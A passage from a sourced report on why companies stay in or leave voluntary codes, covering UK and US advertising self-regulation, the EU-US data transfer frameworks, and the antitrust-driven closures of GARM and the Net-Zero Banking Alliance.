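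Broadcasting is stricter because television and radio stations must enforce ASA rulings as a condition of their licences. If a station persistently runs adverts that break the broadcast code, the ASA can refer it to Ofcom, which can fine the station or withdraw its licence. Organisations such as Clearcast also check broadcast adverts before they air. The Media Leader's *ASA to begin reports on how digital abides by UK ad code* noted that online adverts had no equivalent system at the time.

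The legal threat outside broadcasting has been weaker. The ASA's *Trading Standards referrals* page says Trading Standards decides for itself whether to act on a referral. The Buckinghamshire and Surrey office handles these cases and can seek undertakings from traders or prosecute them, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*. The ASA says it rarely needs to refer anyone. Mondaq's *Received an adverse ASA decision?*, a commentary by lawyers, says ASA rulings have occasionally led to official action but that most advertisers have not been much worried by this.

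Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. Previously, the authority had to go to court. According to Mondaq, a breach of the advertising codes is probably also a breach of the law, so an ASA ruling can alert the authority to a case. This may give advertisers more reason to settle with the ASA early, although lawyers who advise them have a commercial reason to stress the danger.

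### The High Court and the fastest sanction

CAP's procedures let its compliance team act without an ASA ruling when an advert is in "clear-cut breach" of the code, meaning that the rules cannot reasonably be read another way. The team contacts the advertiser and then asks a platform to take the advert down. For fraudulent or dangerous adverts, it may contact the platform first.

In a case involving a tax firm, the High Court has found that CAP had no power to judge adverts and have them removed from Facebook (Young, 2026, *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules*). Platforms can presumably still remove adverts under their own terms, and the ASA's formal rulings are a separate procedure. But if CAP must wait for a ruling each time, it will struggle to police online advertising nearly as quickly as it does now.

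The ASA makes few formal rulings. According to its *2025 complaints and cases in context*, it resolved complaints about 25,397 adverts in 2025 and formally investigated only 383 of them. It investigated another 2,794 informally and did not investigate the rest. Yet companies changed or removed 22,383 adverts that year because of the system's work. Most of those changes probably came from the ASA's own monitoring, since investigations of complaints led to action in only about 3,000 cases. Its software scanned nearly 60 million online adverts in 2025, and staff reviewed the ones it flagged.

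ASA and CAP's *Mid-year report 2025* says the two bodies enforced 97% of formal investigations between January and June, up from 92% a year earlier. This rate covers only the small number of cases that reached a formal investigation.

### A levy that advertisers can refuse

Advertisers must obey the code, but paying for the system is voluntary. The levy is 0.1% of what they spend on display advertising, according to the ASA's *Our funding*. The rate for direct mail is 0.2%. Media agencies add the levy to advertisers' invoices and pass it to a separate body, the Advertising Standards Board of Finance (Asbof). A sister body, Basbof, collects the levy on broadcast adverts.

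Nobody at the ASA, Asbof or Basbof knows which advertisers pay. This protects the ASA from suspicion that it favours those who do, but it also means that refusing to pay carries no stigma, so in theory free riding should be widespread.

Inertia seems to be the main thing that keeps advertisers paying the levy. Agencies apply it by default, so an advertiser has to opt out, according to *SRO Funding Overview* (2018), a guide from ICAS, an international council of advertising standards bodies. Royal Mail Wholesale's *ASBOF has changed address* (2020) explains that businesses that advertise by post through Royal Mail's wholesale customers can ask for the money back, but they have to apply to Asbof's treasurer. Because the levy is only 0.1 or 0.2 per cent, few finance directors will go to that trouble.

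However, when the industry introduced the levy on broadcast adverts, 20–30% of the members of the Incorporated Society of British Advertisers were withholding payment, according to sources close to the society cited in WARC (2004). The ASA took over the regulation of broadcast advertising that year despite these refusals. Because payment is anonymous, nobody can say whether those advertisers later paid.

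Direct online buying is now a bigger problem for the levy than refusals to pay. About four-fifths of British advertising money goes online, and advertisers can buy much of that space from platforms without an agency to collect the levy. Google lets some of its direct search advertisers pay, but they have to opt in. ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce* says regulation may be unable to keep pace with the market under the old funding model. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, discussed the shrinking levy with advertising lawyers in April 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *What we learned from the ASA's Guy Parker in our GALA keynote* (2026).

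Platforms have filled part of the funding gap. Google began contributing directly in 2020, and Meta and TikTok have done so since 2021. Google and Meta are also providing interim funding while the taskforce looks for a permanent solution. Either company could now cause a funding crisis by stopping its payments, whereas an advertiser that opts out of the 0.1% levy has no leverage. The ASA also regulates the adverts from which both companies earn their money.

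### What platforms do for the ASA

The ASA also depends on platforms to remove adverts. It ran a pilot of its *Intermediary and Platform Principles* with ten companies from 2022 to 2023. Under the principles, participating companies must tell advertisers about the CAP code, require them to follow it, help publicise the ASA, and help remove adverts from companies that persistently break the rules. All ten companies did what the principles required, according to the ASA's *Intermediary and Platform Principles Pilot Final Report*.

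The platforms agreed to this pilot in the same year that the government consulted on new regulation of online advertising. In its response, the government said it planned legislation to make companies throughout the advertising supply chain share responsibility for illegal adverts and for protecting children. The timing fits the theory that companies volunteer to head off a law. But the platforms had cooperated informally with the ASA for many years, and the principles mostly described what the larger platforms already did.

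Twitter was one of the ten, so it was cooperating with a British advertising regulator at around the time it left the EU's disinformation code. The two cases differ because misleading adverts are usually illegal already, removing a few on request takes little effort, and advertisers were Twitter's customers. In January 2025 CAP named Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo as examples of companies that remove adverts when it notifies them. It did not name X, but the list wasn't meant to be complete.

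The ASA planned to launch a permanent version from summer 2026, in which platforms would act as "back-stop" enforcers against advertisers who repeatedly break the code. The High Court's ruling complicates this arrangement, because a platform that removes an advert at CAP's request may want to know whether CAP was entitled to make the request.

### The American system and its referrals

The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the non-profit BBB National Programs, hears disputes about whether American adverts are truthful. Most cases come from competitors, and NAD starts about a fifth itself. It can recommend that an advertiser change or drop a claim, and either side can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board. If an advertiser refuses to take part or rejects the recommendation, NAD may refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law on deceptive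 advertising.

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 143 closed cases, 10% more than the year before.

| Outcome in 2025 | Cases |
|---|---|
| NAD found the claims supported | 6 |
| NAD supported some claims and recommended changes to others | 28 |
| NAD recommended changing or dropping the claims | 58 |
| NAD closed the case administratively | 19 |
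| NAD closed a compliance review without a referral | 20 |
| NAD made a referral after a compliance review | 4 |
| NAD made a referral in an original case | 8 |

NAD thus referred about 7% of its original cases and a sixth of its compliance reviews to government. The report doesn't give an overall compliance rate, and the reviews are a poor guide to it because NAD doesn't choose them at random. Still, NAD found fault with at least part of the advertising in 86 of the 92 cases it decided on the merits, and most advertisers apparently accept these decisions, or at least avoid a referral.

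BBB National Programs' totals include referrals to the FTC but not their outcomes, so it is much harder to say what the FTC does with them. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in 2025 that the agency would continue to take referrals, according to GALA's *Inside NAD 2025*. But accepting a referral doesn't commit the FTC to investigating it or penalising the company. NAD's influence may therefore depend more on advertisers' wish to avoid the FTC's attention than on anything the FTC regularly does.

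### T-Mobile's refusal

The best-known recent refusal arose from a dispute between two mobile phone companies. In October 2025 AT&T launched a television advert in which the actor Luke Wilson called T-Mobile "the master of breaking promises". According to AT&T's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the advert also described T-Mobile as the company "most challenged for deceptive ads", and a press release said that NAD had asked T-Mobile to correct its claims 16 times in four years.

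NAD forbids participants to use its decisions for promotion because companies might stop submitting to a process that gave their rivals advertising material. On 24 October, NAD found that AT&T had broken this rule and demanded that it withdraw the promotional material immediately (BBB National Programs, 2025). AT&T sued NAD's parent body in a federal court in Texas, arguing that NAD's rules were largely not binding (Broadband Breakfast, *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit*, 2025).

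Meanwhile AT&T had asked NAD to examine T-Mobile's claim that its 5G network had more capacity than its competitors'. T-Mobile declined to take part. It told MediaPost that the claim was true, but that AT&T's position in the lawsuit raised serious concerns about the confidentiality of anything T-Mobile shared (*T-Mobile Refuses To Participate In NAD Proceeding*). On 10 December NAD said it would refer the case to the FTC, to state attorneys general and to the platforms that had carried the claim (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

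The lawsuit ended nine days later. MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile* reports that NAD withdrew its demand and told AT&T that the advert didn't break its rules after all, and that AT&T dropped the case the next day. T-Mobile no longer had its stated reason for refusing, but there is no sign that it went back and defended the 5G claim, or that the FTC acted on the referral. T-Mobile seems to have suffered very little from refusing.

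T-Mobile remained in the system despite refusing one case. On 8 January 2026 NAD decided another of AT&T's challenges, and T-Mobile chose to appeal to the system's own review board (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain T-Mobile Claims Supported*, 2026). Two weeks later the board found that T-Mobile had failed to follow its recommendations in a separate case that Verizon had brought about savings claims (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations*, 2026). The refusal, the appeal and the finding all came within two months.

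Participation gives each company a quick way to challenge its rivals' adverts, a benefit that codes on disinformation don't offer. T-Mobile gets this benefit even though it is more often the target. Of the cases NAD closed in 2025, T-Mobile was the target of 11, counting four compliance reviews, and the challenger in only four. It brought three of its challenges against Verizon or Verizon's Total Wireless brand and the other against Boost Mobile. NAD also rejected one of Verizon's challenges to T-Mobile's adverts outright. A company that leaves would find it awkward to bring complaints of its own, and its rivals could take their complaints to court instead.

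AT&T's lawsuit may matter more than T-Mobile's refusal, because NAD gave way to a company willing to litigate over a single advert. If NAD's rules bind participants only when they agree, a large advertiser can use the process against its rivals and contest the parts it dislikes.

### The broadcasters' code that antitrust law broke up

American broadcasters once had a code with much stronger control over access to audiences. Most commercial television stations subscribed to the Television Code of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB). Besides setting rules on content, it limited how many minutes of commercials stations could air each hour, how often they could interrupt programmes, and how many products a single commercial could promote.

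The federal government sued the association in June 1979. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982), the complaint alleged that the association had conspired to restrain trade by adopting and enforcing parts of the code. Competing stations that agree to sell less airtime can charge more for it, even though viewers might welcome fewer commercials.

In March 1982 Judge Harold Greene ruled that the limit on products was illegal in itself. He later explained in *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (Greene, 1982) that the limit artificially increased demand for airtime and favoured companies with large advertising budgets. The other limits were due to go to trial, but the association settled. The consent decree that Greene approved in November ordered the association to cancel all three sets of limits and barred it from adopting new ones for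 ten years. Each station could still set its own limits independently.

A campaign group, Action for Children's Television, asked the court to preserve the limits on advertising to children. Greene sympathised but said that only Congress could exempt an agreement from antitrust law for the sake of a good cause. (Antitrust law later threatened another advertising scheme, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media.)

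The decree ended the code's limits on advertising time but left its rules on content in place. NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* reports that broadcasting officials thought all the restrictions might eventually go. The association abandoned the rest of the code in 1983, although no wave of resignations had forced it to.

Stations may have stayed partly because the code made them money. If a station gained more from higher prices than it lost by selling less time, K, the extra cost of staying in the earlier inequality, could have been negative. The limits may have had little effect on other stations, since Greene saw no evidence that every station had used all the time the code allowed. The code's long life is therefore not good evidence that companies will keep making sacrifices for the public.

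### Do the schemes last because intermediaries control access to audiences?

The British system can bind companies that never agreed to its codes by controlling their access to the media. This works best in broadcasting, where a station can lose its licence for carrying adverts that break the rules and so has a strong reason to refuse them.

The evidence from online advertising is mixed. The ASA collected nearly 6,000 paid-for alcohol adverts in early 2025 and found that 96% appeared to comply with the rules on alcohol. Only 57% of the influencer adverts it reviewed on Instagram and TikTok were properly labelled, up from 35% in a 2021 study that covered only Instagram. The theory roughly predicts this gap, because influencers can post adverts without buying space from a platform, as alcohol brands have to.

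But the alcohol study found possible problems in 48% of adverts for alcohol-free drinks, often because they didn't state the alcohol content clearly. Those adverts went through the same kinds of platform. Alcohol brands probably know the rules better and have more to lose from a scandal, so the platforms may deserve less credit for the 96% than it seems.

The ASA's mid-year figures are also awkward for the theory. Of the adverts that companies changed or withdrew in the first half of 2025, 84% were in space they hadn't paid for, such as their own websites and social media accounts. Platforms can remove a post, but no media owner can refuse a company space on its own website. The ASA can only make the site less visible in paid search, embarrass the company or call in the law. Yet many of these companies complied anyway. (The theory has a partial defence here: media owners may have turned away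 bad paid adverts before the ASA ever saw them.)

The American system is the clearest exception. NAD reports some cases to platforms, but it mainly relies on competitors who want a forum for complaints and advertisers who would rather avoid the FTC. It has handled cases for more than 50 years without the British system's network of contracts. Intermediaries therefore seem helpful for holding a scheme together, and particularly useful against companies outside it, but not necessary.

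### Do they last because they ask little?

Critics of advertising self-regulation argue that companies support the systems because they are a cheap alternative to real regulation. An advertiser that loses a case has often already used the advert for weeks. The ASA can't fine it, and NAD can only recommend changes. The rules largely repeat consumer law, and the levy is tiny. Nicky Morgan, the ASA's chair, acknowledges in the annual report that calls to ban or regulate advertising continue to grow.

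If most of a code restates the law, a company gains very little by leaving, which helps explain why X stayed in the EU's hate speech code. FTC commissioner Mark Meador has said that industry self-regulation "is better for everyone than government regulation", and large advertisers presumably agree.

But some demands are substantial. Mondaq notes that a company that has to withdraw an advert can lose its whole investment in the campaign. In 2025 the ASA ruled that injectable weight-loss treatments are prescription-only medicines, which companies can't advertise to the public even without naming the product. That rules out an obvious way for an online pharmacy to find customers. AT&T went to federal court to avoid withdrawing one commercial.

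The criticism applies most to companies that don't need a good reputation. A scammer who expects to disappear within weeks won't care about an entry on the ASA's website, and platforms earn money from the scammer's adverts until somebody removes them. Ofcom concluded in July 2026 that technology companies had not done enough about scam adverts, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026). It has drafted a code with nearly 40 measures, including bans on people who post scam adverts and steps to stop them opening new accounts. Once the code takes effect, the largest platforms will for the first time have a legal duty to tackle scam advertising.

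## Transatlantic data transfer schemes, where leaving ends a legal benefit

EU law restricts sending personal data outside the EU. Companies can send it freely only where the European Commission has decided that the data will get adequate protection. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the two sides agreed on a substitute in 2000. Under it, an American company promises to follow a published set of privacy principles, and the Commission accepts that data sent to that company is adequately protected.

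Three schemes have worked this way. Safe Harbor ran from 2000 until the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015. Privacy Shield replaced it in 2016 and ran until the court struck it down in July 2020. *U.S.-EU Privacy Shield and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Archick and Fefer, 2021), a briefing for the US Congress, traces both. The third scheme, the Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since July 2023.

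A company that leaves the Data Privacy Framework loses a legal basis for receiving data from Europe, which is a larger benefit than any code on disinformation or advertising gives its members. Leaving the GPAI Code also has a smaller effect, because the company loses only a convenient way to show that it complies with the law.

### How a company joins

1. The company drafts a privacy policy that commits it to the principles and names a body to hear complaints from Europeans.
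2. It applies to the US Department of Commerce, which checks the policy and puts the company on a public list.
3. From that date, organisations in the EU can send it personal data under the scheme.
4. If the company breaks its promise, or claims to belong when it doesn't, the FTC can pursue it for deceiving consumers.

Joining is voluntary, but any company that joins must comply with the scheme's principles. The seven main ones require it, among other things, to tell people how it uses their data, keep the data secure, let people see what it holds about them and take responsibility when it passes data to others.

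Companies don't need to be members to have market access, because they have other ways to transfer data. The most common is standard contractual clauses, which are EU-approved template terms that the sender and recipient add to their contract. Archick and Fefer report that these generally cost more than Privacy Shield did, and that most firms would need to hire specialists to map their data. Annual fees for the Data Privacy Framework range from $260 to $5,530, depending on revenue, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2026). The scheme is therefore most valuable to smaller companies, which make up 62% of its members.

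### How a company leaves

A company must recertify every year. The Department of Commerce sends reminders a month, two weeks and a day before the deadline, and removes any company that misses it, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024). The department also publishes an "inactive list" that gives the reason for each removal, such as lapse or withdrawal. A company that does nothing therefore loses its membership, whereas inertia keeps British advertisers paying their levy.

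A company that withdraws can't receive any more data under the scheme, but it still has duties towards the data it already holds. It must tell the department which of three things it will do:

- return or delete the data;
- keep the data, continue to apply the principles to it and confirm this every year;
- keep the data and protect it in another approved way, such as through standard contractual clauses.

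The U.S. Department of Commerce sent a questionnaire to companies that had left Privacy Shield but kept data, asking them to verify what they had done with the data and what they would do next.

A company that forgets to recertify can face enforcement action, because its website may still say that it belongs. By June 2020 the FTC (2020) had brought nearly 40 actions against companies that let their certification lapse but still claimed to participate in Privacy Shield or similar programmes.

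RagingWire, a data centre operator later renamed NTT Global Data Centers Americas, claimed membership in its privacy policy until October 2018, although its certification had lapsed in January. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NTT Data Center Subsidiary Settles with FTC in Privacy Spat*, the Department of Commerce asked the company twice to remove the claim or restore its certification, and it ignored both requests until the FTC approached it. The FTC also alleged that the company had broken some of the scheme's requirements while it was a member, and had stopped applying the protections to data collected during that time.

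The settlement bars the company from misrepresenting its participation in such programmes. To take part in Privacy Shield again, it must hire an outside assessor to verify that it is keeping its promises, according to the FTC. These terms are fairly mild. The FTC (2020) finalised them in October 2020, three months after the Court of Justice had ruled that Privacy Shield was no longer a valid basis for transfers.

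### Three years without the benefit

Max Schrems, a privacy activist, had complained about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The court objected to American surveillance law, not to how members behaved. It found that the law let intelligence agencies collect more than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no adequate way to seek redress. European data protection authorities allowed companies no grace period in 2020, although they had allowed four months after the Safe Harbor ruling.

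The Department of Commerce kept running Privacy Shield after the ruling. It processed new applications and renewals and told members that the ruling did not relieve them of their obligations, according to Hunton's *Department of Commerce Publishes FAQs Regarding Impact of Schrems II Decision*. From July 2020 to July 2023, American companies could belong to a scheme that imposed most of its old costs but no longer gave them a legal basis for receiving data from the EU. If companies stay in codes for the legal benefit, we would expect most members to have left during that period.

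| Date | Scheme | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Safe Harbor, when the court struck it down | about 4,500 |
| Mid-2017 | Privacy Shield, after its first year | 2,400 |
| July 2018 | Privacy Shield | over 3,300 |
| July 2020 | Privacy Shield, when the court struck it down | 5,380 |
| June 2021 | Privacy Shield, without the EU benefit | 4,166 |
| November 2023 | Data Privacy Framework | 2,500 |
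| July 2024 | Data Privacy Framework | over 2,800 |
| March 2026 | Data Privacy Framework | over 3,500 |

The 2018 figure comes from the International Trade Administration's *EU-U.S. and Swiss-U.S. Privacy Shield Program Update* (2018), and the November 2023 figure comes from IAPP's *Functions of EU-US Data Privacy Framework take shape*. The counts may not be perfectly comparable. For example, the 2023 figure leaves out companies that were still certifying and affiliates covered by a member's certification.

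Membership had been growing by about 1,000 a year before the ruling, but it fell by 23% in the 11 months after. Archick and Fefer say that many companies were looking for alternatives or had chosen to leave the EU market. Most of the companies on the list in June 2021 had presumably renewed or joined since the ruling, rather than stayed through neglect, because nearly every certification would have come up for renewal in those 11 months.

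By November 2023, membership was 54% below its level at the time of the ruling, even though companies still in Privacy Shield had moved into the new framework automatically. Losing the legal benefit thus seems to have led about half the members to leave, but slowly. Some may have left only after the switch, since members had until October 2023 to update their privacy policies.

The Schrems II ruling does not isolate the effect of Privacy Shield losing its legal value, because it also made the main alternative, standard contractual clauses, harder to use. Companies now had to check case by case whether the destination country's laws undermined the clauses. Some members may also have continued to rely on Privacy Shield in practice. IAPP's *What Privacy Shield organizations should do in the wake of Schrems II* said that nobody realistically expected immediate investigations of thousands of companies,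 and that Britain's data protection regulator had told companies already using the scheme to continue.

### Why so many companies stayed at first

Some companies had promised customers by contract that they would belong to the scheme, and IAPP warned that the ruling did not necessarily end these commitments. This would matter most to companies that process data on behalf of European clients. This reason to stay should have weakened over time, because contracts come up for renewal and clients needed a new legal basis for their transfers anyway. The gradual fall in membership is consistent with that.

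Leaving also took work. Many companies wondered whether to delete the reference to Privacy Shield from their privacy policies, since Europe no longer accepted the scheme as a basis for data transfers. But the scheme required members to mention their participation, so a company had to withdraw formally first. It then had to complete a questionnaire when it left, and another every year if it kept the data it had received under the scheme. LexBlog (2020) advised companies to consider waiting. These burdens were small, but staying was not much of a burden either, particularly for a company that would have to protect European data to a similar standard under standard contractual clauses.

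After Privacy Shield lost its legal value in the EU, the risk of FTC action gave companies a reason to leave. *Early Thoughts on the Schrems II Decision on EU Data Transfers*, a lawyer's note from July 2020, suggested that companies consider withdrawing to avoid such action. In August 2020 the FTC's chairman said the agency would continue to hold companies to their Privacy Shield promises, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Privacy Shield News and Events*. The FTC's March 2022 complaint against the online retailer CafePress included allegations of misrepresentations about Privacy Shield.

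Companies may have stayed in Privacy Shield after the ruling because they expected a successor. On 10 August 2020, less than a month after the ruling, the American commerce secretary and the EU's justice commissioner issued a joint statement, and negotiations followed. In March 2022 the two sides announced an agreement in principle, and the Department of Commerce said that Privacy Shield's name and requirements for companies would stay the same. The name later changed, but companies that had kept up their membership could rely on the new framework immediately, without a fresh application, according to the International Trade Administration's *Important Privacy Shield Program Update* (2023).

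Companies that joined after the ruling are useful evidence because they had no burdens of leaving to avoid. In September 2020, BBB National Programs wrote that some companies were still joining. It sells dispute resolution to members, so it had an interest in saying this, but it was also well placed to know. The new members probably expected a successor scheme or wanted to reassure customers. The Department of Commerce encouraged the second motive by saying that continued participation demonstrated a "serious commitment" to protecting data.

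Most companies seem to have stayed in the first year mainly because they expected a successor, and also because waiting cost little. That expectation explains the whole period less well, since roughly half the members had left by late 2023, although the successor had arrived by then.

Keeping the old scheme running seems mainly to have helped the new one start faster. After Safe Harbor ended, Privacy Shield took a year to reach 2,400 members, while the Data Privacy Framework had 2,500 within about four months. The European Commission reported that the new framework had more members after its first year than Privacy Shield had at the same stage. That comparison is generous to the new framework, since many of its members never had to apply afresh.

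### The framework under challenge again

The Data Privacy Framework has survived one court case so far. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision that the framework gives adequate protection, and lost on 3 September 2025. He appealed on 31 October (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal goes to the Court of Justice, which struck down both earlier schemes. *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) describes the framework as politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington.

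One such shift affects the authority behind the scheme. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ruled against the FTC's independence from the president. noyb, a privacy campaign group whose honorary chairman is Schrems, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that this has major implications for the framework, which relies on the FTC to enforce the principles. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that American and European officials said in November 2026 that neither the ruling nor the continuing litigation endangered the framework. Those officials run the scheme, so they would have been unlikely to say otherwise in public.

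Companies don't seem to be deterred by the legal challenge to the framework. Membership rose by about a quarter between July 2024 and March 2026, through the General Court case and the start of the appeal. Joining is sensible even for a company that expects the courts to strike down the framework, because the fee is low and the company can prepare standard contractual clauses as a fallback.

The growth is weak evidence that members follow the principles. In the framework's first year the Department of Commerce found no compliance problems, but it had relied mainly on ad hoc searches of the web and social media, and the European Commission urged it to do more. When the Commission reported in October 2024, the FTC was investigating several members but had not yet issued any decisions enforcing the framework. BBB National Programs, which handles disputes for about 700 members, dealt with only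 one potentially eligible complaint in the year to July 2026, according to *Data Privacy Framework Services Procedure Report 2025-2026* (Sridhar, Osei-Tutu and Sullivan, 2026). So few complaints could mean that members behave well, or that few Europeans know which American companies hold their data.

### What surviving obligations can do

Under the rule on retained data, a company's duty lasts as long as it keeps the data. Without the rule, a company could collect Europeans' data under a promise and then cancel the promise. A company can end the duty by deleting all the data it received.

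The rule lowers K in the earlier inequality, the amount a company saves by leaving, because a company that quits must still apply the principles to data it has already received. That should discourage some departures, but membership still fell by half after the legal benefit ended. Obligations that continue after a company leaves therefore seem better at protecting the people who relied on its promise than at keeping companies in a scheme.

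The duties that still cover old data after a company withdraws are also hard to enforce. RagingWire drew attention by making a false claim on a public website, and the FTC's allegation about its old data was part of the same case. A company that withdrew properly and then neglected its old data would be much harder to catch, because the Department of Commerce's questionnaire relies on the company's own account. Still, a written confirmation every year gives the FTC a specific statement to challenge if it is false.

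The rule would be hard to copy in other codes. It works because a company that leaves the scheme keeps something it gained through membership, and both sides can identify what that is. When Twitter left the EU disinformation code, it kept nothing comparable to which a continuing duty could apply.

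## Departures under antitrust and political pressure

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), a group of advertisers, closed in 2024, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed in 2025. Both closed after American politicians accused them of breaking antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. No regulator backed either group, and neither offered members a legal benefit comparable to that of the Data Privacy Framework.

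In the earlier inequality, K covers only what it costs to carry out a code's commitments. Membership of these alliances brought another cost, D, which is what a company expects to lose to lawsuits, investigations and official hostility because it belongs:

E + R + L ≥ K + D

Only the part of D that a company would escape by leaving should count. D can be large even if the company has broken no law, since a defendant has to pay its lawyers even if it wins. Neither alliance offered any saving in enforcement (E), so a fairly small D could outweigh members' gains in reputation.

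### GARM and X's lawsuit

Members of the World Federation of Advertisers, including Mars, Mastercard, Procter & Gamble and Unilever, founded GARM in 2019. They wanted to keep their brands away from harmful and misleading material online, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). The federation has repeatedly said that members were free to accept or reject GARM's standards.

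An advertiser can choose on its own to avoid a website without breaking antitrust law, so the dispute was about whether GARM's members had made such decisions together. In July 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of coordinating companies to cut off money to platforms, podcasts and news outlets that its members disliked, and of colluding against X after Elon Musk bought the company.

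X sued the federation and several advertisers about three weeks later. It alleged that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on Twitter in November and December 2022, and that dozens more had substantially reduced their spending, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. The timing fits both a coordinated boycott and separate decisions by many companies worried about a platform that had just dismissed much of its staff. The defendants argued that X had not identified who made any agreement, or when or where they made it.

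X was a member of GARM when it sued. It had rejoined a month earlier, according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*.

Two days after X filed the suit, the federation said that GARM would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024). The closure ended participation for all members, including any that might have preferred to stay. The advertisers still faced legal risk, because X was suing over what they had done in 2022.

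### What the courts have decided about GARM

In March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle, in Texas, dismissed X's case because X had not alleged either that the boycott would help a rival platform corner the market or that the advertisers tried to stop anyone else from advertising on X. She wrote that X's customers had "collectively chose[n] X's competitors over X" (quoted by Simpson Thacher, 2026, the law firm that defended Tyson Foods).

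Boyle held that X would have no antitrust claim even if its allegations were true. She did not decide whether the advertisers had agreed on a boycott. She dismissed most of the claims with prejudice, so X cannot amend and refile them, but it appealed.

The World Federation of Advertisers settled with X during the appeal. In its 29 July statement, *WFA and X settle over GARM litigation* (2026), the federation promised not to restart GARM or form anything similar. It gave up little, since GARM had been closed for almost two years, but X gained a lasting commitment that it had failed to win in court.

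X is still trying to revive its suit against ten advertisers, whose conduct it calls "an unusually brazen group boycott", according to MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026). The US Department of Justice has backed X's appeal. The advertisers reply that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Musk took over, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

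The appeal raises a real legal question about whether X's loss was of a kind that antitrust law covers. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly, they directly harm whoever they are bargaining with. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, thinks Boyle confused the question of X's loss with whether the alleged boycott harmed competition at all. It believes X adequately alleged a covered loss, and takes no position on harm to competition. The appeals court could therefore correct Boyle's reasoning and still uphold the dismissal.

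### What the FTC obtained by settlement

The FTC has been more successful than X. It now has orders against all six of the largest US advertising agency groups, and it got them without having to prove its allegations at trial.

In September 2025 the FTC gave final approval to the first order, a settlement that let Omnicom buy The Interpublic Group (IPG) for $13.5 billion. Omnicom may no longer deny advertising money to publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly tells it to. A monitor checks that Omnicom complies.

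In April 2026 the FTC and eight states filed a complaint against WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC alleged that the agencies had worked through GARM and an American trade body to set a common "Brand Safety Floor", and that websites carrying "misinformation" fell below it and risked losing all advertising. The three agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*. Havas later accepted a similar order, and the FTC notes that a court has approved it. The court's approval makes the order legally binding but is not a finding that the agencies colluded.

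Boyle's ruling is consistent with these orders because the FTC's theory differs from X's. X complained as a seller whose customers had stopped buying, while the FTC complained that agencies had agreed on one standard when they should have been competing to offer clients better brand-safety tools. Such an agreement can worry antitrust authorities even if everyone joined willingly, as the American broadcasters found in 1982.

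Defenders of the advertisers say the orders restrict lawful choices. Elise Phillips of the campaign group Public Knowledge said that the Omnicom order "polices lawful expressive conduct" and involves the government in deciding which outlets should receive advertising money, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions* (2025). The exception for clients' instructions partly addresses her objection, since a brand can still avoid any website it likes. But the brand has to make that decision itself, and a large part of GARM's purpose was to share that work.

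The orders also create a problem for voluntary codes, because a promise that depends on what rivals do, like TikTok's on fact-checking, looks more like an agreement between competitors than a decision a company makes on its own. Such a condition makes a code more stable, but it might also make the code easier to attack under American law.

### The banks that left the climate alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched by a United Nations finance initiative in 2021, had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Members promised to cut the emissions linked to their operations and financing to net zero by 2050. They also had to align their financing with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, according to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*.

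Some American lawmakers alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). Their concern was presumably that banks competing to lend to oil and gas companies were agreeing to lend them less. No court appears to have ruled on this before the alliance closed.

Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024. The six largest American banks then left in just over a month, and banks elsewhere followed.

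| Date | Banks leaving |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs |
| 20 December 2024 | Wells Fargo |
| 31 December 2024 | Citigroup and Bank of America |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley |
| 7 January 2025 | JPMorgan Chase |
| Mid-January 2025 | Several of Canada's largest banks |
| 11 July 2025 | HSBC |
| 1 August 2025 | Barclays |
| 7 August 2025 | UBS |

In April 2025, after the North American departures and before the European ones, the remaining members voted to drop the strict requirement to align with 1.5°C. On 27 August the alliance opened a vote on replacing membership with published guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025). Members approved the change, and the alliance stopped operating on 3 October.

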